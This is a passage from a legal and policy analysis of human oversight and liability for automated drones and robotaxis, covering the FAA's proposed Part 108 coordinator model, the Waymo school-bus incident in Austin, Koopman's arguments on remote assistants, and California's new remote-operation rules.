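The FAA, quoted by DroneXL, gives two main reasons. First, automation now does most of what a pilot does. A drone has no responsible person on board, so the industry already relies on technology to keep flights safe, and the FAA expects the pilot's role to keep shrinking. Second, the Part 107 certificate is meant for a different purpose. It requires a knowledge test but no test of flying skill, because many Part 107 users are individuals who might not otherwise know the airspace rules. Under what the FAA calls a "corporate responsibility model", a Part 108 company would have to train its own staff and satisfy the FAA that its whole operation was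 safe.

The first reason is convincing about manual flying skill, which matters little if nobody flies the aircraft by hand. It is less convincing about judgement, because somebody still has to decide whether to launch with a storm approaching, and a pilot's training covers that too. Badgi points out that the proposal moves responsibility for such training from the certification system to the company.

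### What a coordinator can tell a drone to do

The proposal would prohibit flying by hand, including with joysticks, yokes, throttles or rudder pedals. A coordinator could use buttons, knobs or a touchscreen to give simple commands, such as a change of speed, altitude or heading, and the drone would determine how to execute them. The FAA calls this "simplified user interaction".

According to the training company Pilot Institute, the aircraft itself would have to stay stable in bad weather or after an equipment failure, and detect and avoid other aircraft that broadcast their position. Software would compare the drone's planned route with those of other drones before a flight and resolve any conflicts, then check during the flight that the drone was keeping to its plan. The operating company could run these traffic services itself or buy them from an "automated data service provider", a new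 kind of business that the FAA would regulate under a companion rule.

So a coordinator who saw a drone heading for a column of smoke could turn it away, but could not steer it by hand between two buildings. There is a good safety argument for this limit, because a hurried person has fewer ways to crash a drone that accepts only a few simple commands. The Nogales pilot was able to stop his aircraft's engine because he had full control of the aircraft.

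The restriction would also exclude any drone that can be flown manually, according to an interview in Autonomy Global's *Drone Policy Update*, so many Part 107 pilots would have to buy new aircraft.

### How many drones for each coordinator

The proposal sets no single ratio of aircraft to coordinators. The manufacturer would state the ratio in its operating instructions, and the FAA says it would assess, case by case, plans to fly several drones at once. According to Autonomy Global's (2025) guide to the draft, a company also may not give coordinators more aircraft than they can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions.

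Commentators disagree on how many drones one person may supervise under a permit. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* says the draft allows only one drone per supervisor under the more restrictive permits, while Pilot Institute says that coordinators can monitor several and mentions no such exception. The final rule ought to clarify this, because a delivery business that needs one employee for every drone in the air may not be worth running.

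The permits do have numerical limits, but these apply to the company's fleet and say nothing about an individual's workload.

| Permit | Maximum fleet | Maximum weight of each drone |
|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | 55 pounds |
| Aerial surveying | 25 | 110 pounds |
| Agriculture | 10 | 1,320 pounds |
| Recreation | 1 | 55 pounds |

A delivery company with 100 drones might need one coordinator or fifty to comply, depending on the manufacturer's ratio of drones to coordinators. Pilot Institute notes that certificates often remove the limit on fleet size. That leaves the ratio as the main protection against overloading staff.

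A manufacturer has an interest in a high ratio of aircraft to human supervisors, because its customers save on wages. The FAA would accept the aircraft based on a declaration that it meets industry-developed standards, and could demand the test data behind that declaration. Whether this is an adequate check depends on how often the FAA asks for the data and whether its staff can judge if the tests support the ratio.

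### One coordinator and twenty delivery drones

Suppose a manual allows one coordinator for 20 delivery drones. How would that person fare on information, time, skill and authority?

The coordinator would probably see a map with the drones' positions, routes and warnings. Even an attentive coordinator would not see a low-flying helicopter on this map if it was not broadcasting its position, and the drone might not detect it either. According to DroneXL, most police and other government aircraft do not broadcast their position when flying low. Drones would have to detect aircraft that are not broadcasting automatically only in the most crowded of the FAA's five population categories, which covers areas within half a mile of a group of 2,500 people or more. In much of the remaining low-level airspace, a helicopter like this would have to give way to the drone.

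The ratio affects the time condition most directly. Twenty drones sharing one person's attention equally get three minutes each per hour. That may be enough when almost nothing goes wrong, but a drone flying at 60 miles per hour covers about 270 metres in the ten seconds a coordinator might take to notice and understand a warning. A drone that loses all lift at 400 feet, the proposal's normal ceiling, reaches the ground in about five seconds, ignoring air resistance, which is too little time for a coordinator to do much, even with only one drone to watch.

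A thunderstorm or the failure of a data service could affect all 20 drones at once, and the coordinator might have to choose which to deal with first. The general limit on workload covers emergencies, so a company that tested its ratio of drones to coordinators only in quiet conditions would not have shown that it complied. The proposal also limits staff to 14 hours on duty in a day and 50 in a week, and requires ten hours' rest before each shift. Even so, a coordinator is unlikely to react quickly in the fourteenth hour of watching reliable machines.

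A coordinator would need at least five hours of supervised experience on the particular make and model within the previous 12 months. The Nogales pilot had 27 hours on the Predator B, which did not prepare him for the failure he faced. The comparison is a little unfair, because a delivery drone with four buttons is far easier to operate, but five hours of uneventful deliveries would teach a coordinator very little about emergencies. Any further training would depend on the company's own programme, because training under the draft does not lead to an FAA certificate, as Ernst explains to energy companies in *The Fine Print of Part 108*.

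The coordinator would have authority to intervene in a flight, within the limits of the interface, but may not have authority to refuse one. The supervisor has final authority, so a coordinator who wanted to ground the fleet on a busy evening might need the supervisor's permission. A remote pilot in command has legal authority to refuse a flight, and could lose their certificate by agreeing to one they should have refused. A coordinator has no certificate to lose, and is more likely to lose their job by refusing a flight than by agreeing to it.

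The coordinator could help with slow problems, such as deteriorating weather or a new flight ban around a wildfire, but would be nearly useless against fast ones. Placing responsibility on the company is therefore sensible, provided that the company does not cite the coordinator as its safeguard against failures that take five seconds.

### Arguments over the company-based model

The official Federal Register record shows 1,025,014 comments on the FAA's proposal (FAA, 2025), while Huber (2025) reports nearly 3,100 in *Part 108*, an article for a helicopter industry magazine. The larger figure probably includes mass submissions that the docket groups together.

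AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, supports the basic idea. Its *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* argues that a company-based model gives clear lines of accountability, with FAA oversight as a backstop. The Nogales crash supports this model better than any argument about automation, because organisations were responsible for the pilot's training, the unreliable consoles and the lever. A rule addressed to the company applies to the people who can fix such problems before a flight. *Part 108*, by the training school Drone U, also favours approving organisations over certifying each pilot, but it calls for staff to keep a manual override for when systems degrade.

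Commercial UAV News objects that assigning responsibility to "organizations" rather than "people" amounts to self-regulation, and compares it with what happened in banking. This seems overstated, because the FAA would still approve operations, inspect records and punish violations. The company would also have to record which staff it assigned to each flight, so individuals could still be identified. But the objection has some merit where the company would assess itself, such as when deciding whether its supervisor was qualified.

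Some in the industry want to keep the remote pilot. The delivery company DroneUp "unequivocally opposes" removing the position and considers "flight coordinator" an ambiguous title. If the FAA keeps the coordinator role, DroneUp wants its training to match what air-ambulance helicopter companies must give their control-centre staff. That would address the skill problem more directly than a new title would. A knowledge test like Part 107's would show that coordinators knew the airspace rules, but not that they could handle 20 warnings at once.

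The ban on manual control also met strong opposition. According to a summary of the comments by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), operators argued that the ban would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground businesses that depend on skilled pilots. The proposal would also end new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight, so a company that inspects power lines with one experienced pilot per drone could not simply continue under the old rules.

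These operators have a good case, but it does not extend to delivery fleets. A pilot who flies one drone by hand every day can plausibly rescue it in an emergency, but a coordinator who is watching 19 other drones and has not touched a joystick for months probably can't. A counter-proposal that DroneXL (2025) published in September would keep a responsible pilot where there is real piloting to do. It would leave most of Part 108 in place and add a category for low-risk flights under a certificated remote pilot in command, either by hand or along simple pre-programmed routes.

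Organisations of crewed-aircraft pilots were more worried about collisions. FLYING reports that the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) and the Air Line Pilots Association feared the proposal would increase the risk to traditional aviation. AOPA's *Aviators seek revisions to proposed drone rule* describes its work with groups representing firefighting, agricultural and balloon pilots, all of whom fly low. AOPA wants to keep the existing principle that the more manoeuvrable aircraft gives way, and to require drones to detect every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts its position. DroneUp also opposes giving drones priority over aircraft that do not broadcast, but it wants all crewed aircraft to be required to carry broadcasting equipment.

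The choice would affect liability as well as safety. If a drone had priority and collided with a crop-spraying plane, the drone company could argue that the plane's pilot had broken the right-of-way rule, and a court might reduce the pilot's damages. The pilot would then bear part of the loss for failing to avoid a small object that is very hard to see from a cockpit. AOPA's version would leave that risk with the company that chose the drone's sensors. The pilots' case is stronger now that, as Ryan notes, the US Government Accountability Office has found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

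### Regulatory duties and compensation

Part 108 would set a company's duties to the FAA, but its liability to anyone its drone injures would still depend mainly on state law.

A state court deciding whether a company was negligent can look at the federal rules. In many states, a breach of a safety regulation is evidence of negligence, and in some it can be enough to establish the breach of duty. Compliance usually does not rule out negligence, so a company that kept to the manufacturer's ratio could still lose if a jury thought that no careful company would have given one person so many drones.

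Companies may reply that federal safety standards displace the state's standard of reasonable care. American courts have disagreed about how far they do so in aviation. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held in *Abdullah v. American Airlines* (1999) that federal law sets the standard of care for aviation safety, although injured passengers can still recover damages under state law. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), the same court allowed state product liability claims over aircraft design to proceed. If other courts applied the *Abdullah* approach to drones, a weak federal staffing rule in Part 108 could become the most that victims could demand.

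A few states have laws more favorable to claimants. New Jersey, for example, makes aircraft owners liable for damage on the ground without proof of fault. The statute's drafters did not have delivery drones in mind, but a claimant could argue that the word "aircraft" covers drones, as it did in Pirker's case.

### Two Amazon drones and a crane

On October 1, 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the boom of a construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one after the other. Emergency workers checked one person for possible smoke inhalation. The FAA and the NTSB opened investigations. Amazon suspended deliveries in the area and resumed them within days. It said it had found no fault in the drones or their supporting technology and would inspect the landscape more carefully for moving obstructions such as cranes.

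Amazon was flying as an air carrier under Part 135, which also governs small charter airlines. Part 107 did not apply, partly because the drones weighed about 80 pounds. They would also be too heavy for a delivery permit under Part 108, so Amazon would need a certificate, which has a limit of 110 pounds.

| Rules | Who would answer to the FAA for the crash |
|---|---|
| Part 107, if it had applied | The remote pilot in command, and possibly the company that authorised the flight |
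| Part 135, the actual rules | Amazon as certificate holder, and the pilot in command |
| Part 108 as proposed | Amazon as operator, and probably its operations supervisor |

The main question under Part 108 would be whether Amazon had done enough to identify hazards along the route. The FAA's summary of the proposal describes technology for avoiding aircraft that broadcast their position, which a crane does not do. Amazon would have needed another way to find out about the crane, and its later promise of better inspections suggests that its existing checks were not good enough.

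Suppose falling wreckage had broken a construction worker's arm. The worker's claim would look much the same under all three sets of rules. Amazon could be liable for its own negligence in checking the route and vicariously liable for a careless employee. It also designs the drones, so a product liability claim would be against Amazon too. Amazon might blame the crane's operator, for instance if the crane was tall enough to require notice to the FAA and nobody gave it. Arizona generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the damages, so the worker would bear the risk that one of them could not pay.

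The worker's lawyers would probably find it easier to build a case on the second drone. Perhaps nobody knew about the crane before the first impact, but afterwards Amazon's systems had lost contact with a drone at a known location while another was on its way there. If the impacts were a minute apart, a coordinator could have ordered a change of heading, and the lawyers would ask why nobody did. If they were five seconds apart, a better question would be why the software did not reroute the second drone automatically.

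Part 108 would help them find out. Amazon would have to record each flight's path and the staff assigned to it, and report any operation that caused more than $500 in property damage. As the manufacturer, it would also have to keep flight data for at least two years. Arizona also gives injured people two years to sue, so a worker who waited until the last week to sue without first asking Amazon to preserve the data might find that it had been deleted.

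## The Waymo robotaxi that passed a school bus on a remote worker's answer

Perhaps nobody had time to save Amazon's second drone, but the Waymo car had already stopped. On the morning of January 12, 2026, the empty robotaxi was standing in front of a school bus in Austin, Texas, and it drove past only after a remote worker gave the wrong answer to a question. There was no crash. The worker could not steer or brake the car, so the incident is a good test of whether somebody who only supplies information can be liable for what the car then does.

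### Six vehicles on East Oltorf Street

The westbound bus had stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students, according to the NTSB's preliminary account. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side, were extended. East Oltorf Street has no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

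The Waymo was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo followed, bringing the number of vehicles that passed the bus to six.

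The NTSB has not said what the agent saw, how long the agent looked or why the agent answered "No". Cars in the lane beside the bus were passing between it and the Waymo, and may have briefly blocked the view. They may also have misled the agent, since traffic normally stops for a bus that is loading children. Transmission delay is a less likely explanation, because images usually reach Waymo's US centres within a fraction of a second, and an image showing the bus before it began signalling would probably have had to be several seconds old.

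The agent's location doesn't explain the mistake either. Critics of Waymo have focused on its staff in the Philippines, but a worker in Michigan would satisfy any rule requiring remote staff to be in the United States. Michigan drivers also have to stop for school buses, and the agent didn't need to know Texas law to answer a question about what the bus was doing.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the NTSB was still investigating in November 2026. The agency has not announced a probable cause.

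### A repair that did not cover wrong answers

Waymo had already repaired one fault in how its cars behaved around school buses. It described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed in December 2025 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it, and moved off while its signals were still on. According to the report, Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and finished installing the repair on November 17.

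The Austin school district had warned Waymo about this danger. The district's lawyer wrote in a letter that one car drove past a bus "while the student was still in the road" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2025). Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but Waymo refused because it believed the repair was sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). By January 23, 2026, the district had documented 23 incidents, some of them after the recall (Education Week, 2026).

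The January 12 incident seems to have had a different cause. The repair makes a car remain stationary for a school bus with active signals, and the car did stop and wait until the agent answered. The agent's answer was, in effect, that there was no school bus with active signals. Once the software accepted that answer, the repair probably could not keep the car stopped.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It had found that most of the school bus incidents it examined happened after the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has kept the total confidential, and nobody has published how many of the later incidents involved a remote worker. The second number matters because better driving software will not necessarily stop a car from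 acting on a remote worker's wrong answer. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March, Bot Mutiny reports.

### Seconds of work from a shared pool

Waymo gave its fullest public account of remote assistance in a ten-page letter from Ryan McNamara, its head of operations, replying to Senator Markey's inquiry. The seven companies' published replies also include *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from a driverless truck company.

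When a car sends a request for help with an ambiguous scene, Waymo's system finds an available agent certified for that type of question. Requests range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The agent answers, then returns to a common pool to wait for another car's request. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds", according to McNamara's letter.

While a request is pending, the software keeps driving or keeps the car stopped. It sends some requests even when it could confidently proceed, and it resolves the "vast majority" of them before an agent answers. To show that the software does not automatically follow agents' suggestions, Waymo points to a video in which an agent proposed a route and the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross it. The Event Response Team has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road, but it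 works only at 2 miles per hour, and Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training.

About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. Waymo trains agents on recordings of real events, retests them every six months, and logs everything they do. It measures them on correctness and handling time. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and has to retrain.

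Waymo's system meets some of the requirements for meaningful oversight, because agents are trained to answer the questions they receive and can change what the car does. But an agent hasn't seen the car arrive at the scene and knows that a quick answer matters. In Austin, looking for a few more seconds might have been enough for the agent to answer correctly.

### What the companies withheld

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how busy the agents are. If 3,000 cars each sent one request an hour, 70 agents would each receive about 43 an hour, or one every 84 seconds. At ten requests an hour per car, the same staff could not keep up unless the software resolved most of them before they reached an agent.

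Markey also asked for every crash, near miss or similar event to which remote assistance had contributed. Waymo declined to answer, calling the information confidential. Its letter is dated February 17, five weeks after the Austin incident and two weeks before the NTSB made the agent's answer public. Markey may not have meant to include an illegal pass without a collision, but Waymo's blanket refusal made it impossible to tell. Motional answered that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss.

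The inquiry found that only Waymo used overseas agents and that about half of its agents therefore had no US driving licence. Markey's staff called this an unprecedented safety risk. Local knowledge may well help with unusual signs, but the only error that federal investigators have described in detail came from a US centre. The staff's concern about latency was better supported, since average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds and each company had chosen its own limit.

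Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote that its vehicle would not act on remote guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo, whose car in Austin acted on an answer that conflicted with reality, promised only that its software can reject advice and "is designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe".

That promise can be true and still not cover the Austin case. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors and wait if a cyclist is in the way. Software has a much harder time checking an answer it requested because its own assessment was uncertain, so the safeguard is weakest when the car most needs the agent's answer.

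The replies also show what evidence a claimant could expect to find. Aurora records each session and links it to the worker's user name. May Mobility records its agents' screens but does not keep the raw data sent to them once a session ends. A screen recording would probably show what the agent saw, but not camera footage that the car failed to send.

### If the car had hit a child

Suppose a child had been crossing East Oltorf Street to reach the bus, and the Waymo had hit her and broken her leg. This is plausible, since eleven days later a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries.

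Her family could sue the agent for negligence. The agent's job was to answer a factual question, and a school bus's lights and stop arm are meant to be conspicuous. Injury to a child is the harm the school bus law exists to prevent, so it would be hard to call unforeseeable. The agent might reply that passing cars hid the bus, that the picture was poor, or that the screen offered no way to say "I can't tell", but nobody outside the investigation knows whether any of that is true.

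Causation would be the other dispute. The agent's lawyers would quote Waymo's statement in its letter that the software makes the decisions, usually resolves its own questions and may reject an answer. But according to the NTSB, the car stayed stopped until the answer arrived and then drove. The log should show whether the software was about to move the car anyway, in which case the wrong answer might have made no difference.

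An agent probably could not pay for a serious injury, so the family would be suing mainly to recover from the employer. If Waymo employs the agent, it is vicariously liable. McNamara's letter says that outside firms help run the Philippine centres but does not say who employs the staff in Novi. If another firm employs them, the family would argue that Waymo controlled the work closely enough to be liable for it. To reassure a senator, the letter describes Waymo certifying agents for each task, supervising them directly and withdrawing their certification, which would support the family's argument.

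Waymo could also be negligent itself, even if the agent acted reasonably. By January 12 it knew that its cars had repeatedly passed school buses and that one had done so with a student in the road. The family could argue that a careful company would then have required a second agent to agree, or told its cars to wait until the bus moved, instead of letting one person's one-word answer release a car. Waymo would point out that it had repaired the known defect, that human drivers pass buses too, and that its cars had 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over their first 127 million driverless miles. That record is impressive but does not help much, because a company must still deal with a specific danger it knows about, particularly when the precaution would delay the car by only a minute.

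The third claim would treat Waymo as a manufacturer. In Texas, a person who alleges a defective design must generally show that a safer, feasible alternative was available. A rule requiring the car to wait for the bus might well qualify. The family could also allege a second defect, because Waymo stated in its recall filing that its cars can still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. If the car hit a child anyway, that protection also failed, unless she appeared too suddenly for any driver to stop.

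This claim might fail because of how Texas law defines a manufacturer. The definition requires that a manufacturer also place the product in the stream of commerce, and Waymo owns all the cars in the recall and sells only rides in them. Waymo could argue that it never put the driving software on the market. Courts have not settled how the definition applies to robotaxis, so a careful lawyer would also plead that Waymo designed the software negligently.

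| Claim | What the family would have to prove | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's negligence, with Waymo liable as employer | A reasonable agent would not have answered "No", and the answer set the car moving | Screen recording, message log, employment contract |
| Waymo's own negligence | A careful company would have had a safer procedure | Earlier incidents, the school district's letter, training and staffing records |
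| Defective product | A safer design was feasible and would have prevented the injury | Source code, sensor data, expert testimony |

Waymo would probably pay in all three cases, but it matters which one succeeds because they differ so much in cost. A jury can understand a picture of a stop arm beside the word "No", but a software claim requires expert work, and a family whose child had a broken leg might not find a lawyer willing to finance it.

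### Software as the legal operator

Texas changed its law on automated vehicles in 2025, and no court has yet worked out how the change affects these claims. Under Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025), an automated driving system is the operator of the vehicle when it is engaged. Police send any traffic citation to the vehicle's owner or to the company that holds the state's authorisation. A "human driver" is a person "in" the vehicle, so a remote worker in Michigan cannot be one.

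The older version made the system's owner the operator "solely" for assessing compliance with traffic law, as FindLaw's *§ 545.453. Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle* (2024) shows. The new version replaces "solely" with "including". The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) records the change but does not explain it.

| Text | Who operates the car | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Law before September 2025 | Owner of the driving system | Only compliance with traffic law |
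| S.B. 2807 | The driving system | Operation generally, "including" compliance with traffic law |
| H.B. 5117, a separate 2025 bill | Manufacturer of the driving system | Only liability for a collision |
| State handout for police | Whoever causes the system to engage | Mainly the duties attached to an authorisation |

S.B. 2807 determines who operates the car and who receives the ticket, but it contains no rule about damages and does not excuse carelessness by anyone else. The new wording therefore does not settle the matter, though Waymo might argue that the agent had no driver's duty to breach because the software was the operator. The legislature had a clear model for a damages rule in H.B. 5117 (reproduced by LegiPlex), which would have made the manufacturer the operator when deciding liability for a collision, but S.B. 2807 has no equivalent sentence.

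When a human driver illegally passes a school bus and hits a child, the violation can itself establish negligence. The law takes away that argument here by assigning the violation to the software. A court might still attribute the violation to Waymo, which owns the software and would receive the citation, but the statute doesn't provide for that. The gap is wider in criminal law, because a Texas driver who seriously injures somebody by passing a school bus can go to jail and a driving system can't.

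The agent probably would not count as the operator under the broader description in TxDMV's *SB 2807 LE Handout*, because the driving system was engaged before the agent answered and stayed engaged afterwards. The handout is also only guidance that the state's motor vehicle department wrote for police, and the statute prevails where they differ.

The operator rule took effect on September 1, 2025, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *§ 545.454 — Vehicle Operators* (2026). But the same bill didn't require anyone to comply with that part of the code until May 28, 2026, which was 90 days after the state's final rules took effect, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The Austin incident happened between those dates, which complicates the question of which version applies. Waymo would receive a traffic ticket under either version, since it owns both the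 cars and the software. A lawyer for an injured child might still prefer the old rule, because its use of "solely" plainly leaves negligence law untouched.

Since May 2026 the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) has also been able to suspend or restrict a company's authorisation if its cars cause serious injury or are likely to. The company first gets a chance to correct the problem. TxDMV says it is unlikely to act below that threshold. A single pass of a school bus with no child nearby would perhaps not qualify, but 23 passes in one school district look like a reasonable case for acting before anybody is hurt.

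### The argument that assistants do not drive

Waymo and Aurora both rely on a 2023 best practice on remote assistance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme linked to SAE. It separates assistance from driving much as SAE's standard does. According to Interiano, an assistant cannot perform "safety-critical functions like the dynamic driving task", and Aurora "led the charge" to create the definitions. On this view, a Waymo car that moves after receiving an answer is still driving itself, with better information.

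This argument has considerable merit, because a driver has to watch the road continuously and react within about a second, and an assistant does neither. Aurora compares its staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers about road closures, and nobody considers a dispatcher the driver. The design also tolerates failures that would be disastrous in remote driving. If the connection drops, the car can keep driving itself and find somewhere to stop. Tesla can't make the same argument when its staff take over a car remotely, which they can do at low speed.

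In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that it followed the AVSC best practice, including the distinction between assisting and driving. The audit is evidence that Waymo does what it describes, but it cannot show that an assistant's answer is harmless, because the best practice treats the car's movement as safety-critical and the information the car acts on as advice. American courts accept an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they do not let it set the legal standard.

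### Koopman's stop and go buttons

Koopman is the best-known critic of this position. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, he imagines a trolley that follows a fixed track along a public road, so that the only driving decision is whether to stop or go at traffic lights. He then changes the example a little at a time.

Koopman starts with a person on board a trolley who works the pedals, runs a red light and hits somebody. That person is plainly responsible. Koopman then moves the person to a remote centre with a video feed, and replaces the pedals with two buttons marked "stop" and "go". Next, software takes over most of the decisions while the human watches for mistakes. When the software can't reliably tell whether a light is green or red, it stops the trolley and displays a prompt for the human to answer. Eventually the software is reliable enough that nobody watches, and call-centre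 workers see a trolley only when a prompt appears. The button's signal now passes through a machine learning system, but pressing "go" still makes the trolley go. Finally, the company changes the worker's title from operator to assistant and announces that the worker bears no responsibility for driving.

Koopman argues that nothing technical changed at the last step. He concludes that remote workers owe other road users a duty of care if their advice is likely to change the vehicle's behavior in a way that affects safety. The Austin prompt is very close to the one he imagined, and he added a note about the incident to the essay after the NTSB described it.

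Koopman's trolley argument does not quite show that the remote assistant is a driver. A series of small changes can add up to a large one, and a worker who stops watching the road has given up most of what drivers do. Real robotaxis also make many decisions between an answer and a collision, while Koopman's trolley makes almost none. But his conclusion about duty does not depend on the assistant being a driver, because people who never touch a car can be negligent in directing one. American courts have disagreed about whether a motorist who waves another driver into traffic owes a duty to the person who is then hit. The case against a remote assistant is stronger, since the assistant is trained and paid to answer and knows that a car is waiting.

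Waymo's agents do not drive in SAE's sense, but the agent in Novi probably still owed a duty of care to the children around that bus, so both sides can be right.

Koopman is less persuasive when he writes that companies are "immune" from negligence suits over their technology because negligence applies to people. The family in Austin could sue Waymo for its own negligent procedures. But he is right that companies prefer to fight over a product's design, where they hold most of the evidence, and that a company benefits when people believe no human made a mistake.

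Koopman also examined how Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, described the agents to a Senate committee in February 2026. Waymo called their guidance "just one additional input". In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman replied that an accelerator pedal is also one input among many to a modern car's computer. He challenged Waymo to deny in writing that the agents were drivers. McNamara came close to doing so about two weeks later, writing in a letter that "We do not utilize remote drivers."

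In the same essay, Koopman suggests that a Waymo car drops to Level 2 on SAE's scale while it waits for help, which would mean a human was supervising it for those few seconds. If a Texas court agreed, the software might briefly stop being the operator. This argument seems unlikely to succeed, given SAE's stipulation about assisted systems. S.B. 2807 also deleted the Texas definition's requirement that a system drive "without any intervention or supervision by a human operator".

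### The Cruise robotaxi that might have waited

A better test of Koopman's case is a variation on a real crash. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The car had alerted Cruise's remote centre but did not wait for an answer, so no remote worker could have prevented the dragging.

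Koopman asks what we would think if the car had waited until a worker in Arizona told it that it could pull over, and the worker had then ignored the sights and sounds of a person being dragged until the car shut itself down. Few people would call that worker blameless. Yet the worker would have done what the industry's definition describes, by giving advice to a system that remained in charge.

The example is effective because it separates responsibility from steering. It also assumes, generously, that the worker could tell somebody was under the car. If the cameras did not show her and there was no sound, the fault would lie with whoever designed the system and decided that a remote worker could clear a car to move after a crash. What the agent in Novi could see and hear would decide the case against that agent too.

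Waymo has not entirely removed this problem. Its letter says that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a remote worker has confirmed it. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape on a busy road but dangerous if a person is under the car, and the letter does not explain how the software tells the two situations apart.

Koopman opposes making remote assistants personally responsible for driving decisions, because companies could then blame them when the software failed. He would rather hold the manufacturer responsible whenever its system is engaged, even if the system accepted bad advice. He also wants remote workers to be licensed, and perhaps located in the state where the cars operate, so that courts have jurisdiction over them. The agent in Michigan would not have met the location requirement, but working from Austin would not have made the stop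 arms easier to see.

His two proposals complement each other. A duty of care for the worker gives an injured person a simple claim that the employer normally pays, while manufacturer responsibility covers cases in which the worker did nothing wrong or cannot be found. The second rule would help the family in Austin more. They would have to prove that the car was negligent in passing a school bus, and several cameras on the bus recorded it doing so. They would not need to know who had answered the prompt or why.

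## California's rules for remote drivers and remote assistants

California has adopted part of what Koopman recommends. Under rules its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on April 28, 2026, a person who drives an autonomous vehicle remotely on the state's roads needs an individual permit, but a person who only advises the vehicle, as the agent in Novi did, does not. Whether a worker drives or assists therefore determines whether the DMV checks them, and how closely.

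### One remote operator becomes two

The previous rules, from 2018, had a single category, the "remote operator." California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles* defined this as a licensed person outside the driver's seat who engages and monitors the vehicle and can talk to its occupants. A remote operator "may also have the ability" to drive the vehicle or bring it to a minimal risk condition, but neither ability was required.

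California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for test vehicles replaces this with two roles, remote driver and remote assistant, which it defines much as SAE's standard does. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving task, or only the "fallback", which means taking over or stopping safely after the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. A remote assistant can give advice, set revised goals or tasks for the vehicle, or alert it that it should seek a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for deployed vehicles applies the same requirements to commercial services.

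| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Individual DMV permit | Yes | No |
| Driving licence | Valid for the type of vehicle and held for at least three years | Valid, with no minimum period |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
| Training | On the driving system, the remote tools and when to escalate a problem | The same |
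| Certification by the company | For each type of driving task | For each type of request |
| Fatigue | Company must describe how it will reduce the risk | No equivalent |

The DMV's April 2025 version of the rules would have required permits for assistants too. California DMV's *Express Terms*, the draft of January 2026, no longer included that requirement, and the final text changes the draft's rules on remote staff only slightly. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that permits help the DMV oversee driving records, and assistants do not drive. It adds that assistants change jobs so often that a permit for each one would burden companies.

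The first reason is fair, since a speeding ticket is little evidence of whether someone can recognise a school bus in a poor image. But it is an argument for testing assistants on the work they do, and the DMV leaves that to the companies, with no minimum hours or common exam. The second reason is an argument for more checking, because a workforce that changes often has less experience. The check was also workable for at least one company. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that the DMV reviewed its California-based assistants and added them to its permits.

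A remote assistant's licence can apparently come from any jurisdiction. The rules require only that it be valid, and companies must record which jurisdiction issued it. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines, who hold local licences, therefore seem to qualify.

### Advisers who can stop the car

The DMV's rules require every remote assistant to be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there, with its autonomous functions off. When a company reports how it cleared a stalled car from a traffic lane, it can choose "moved by command issued by the remote assistant". Yet the DMV's definition makes an assistant sound like somebody who can only make suggestions. An earlier draft said the assistant could "provide a command" to reach a minimal risk condition, and the final text softens this to an alert.

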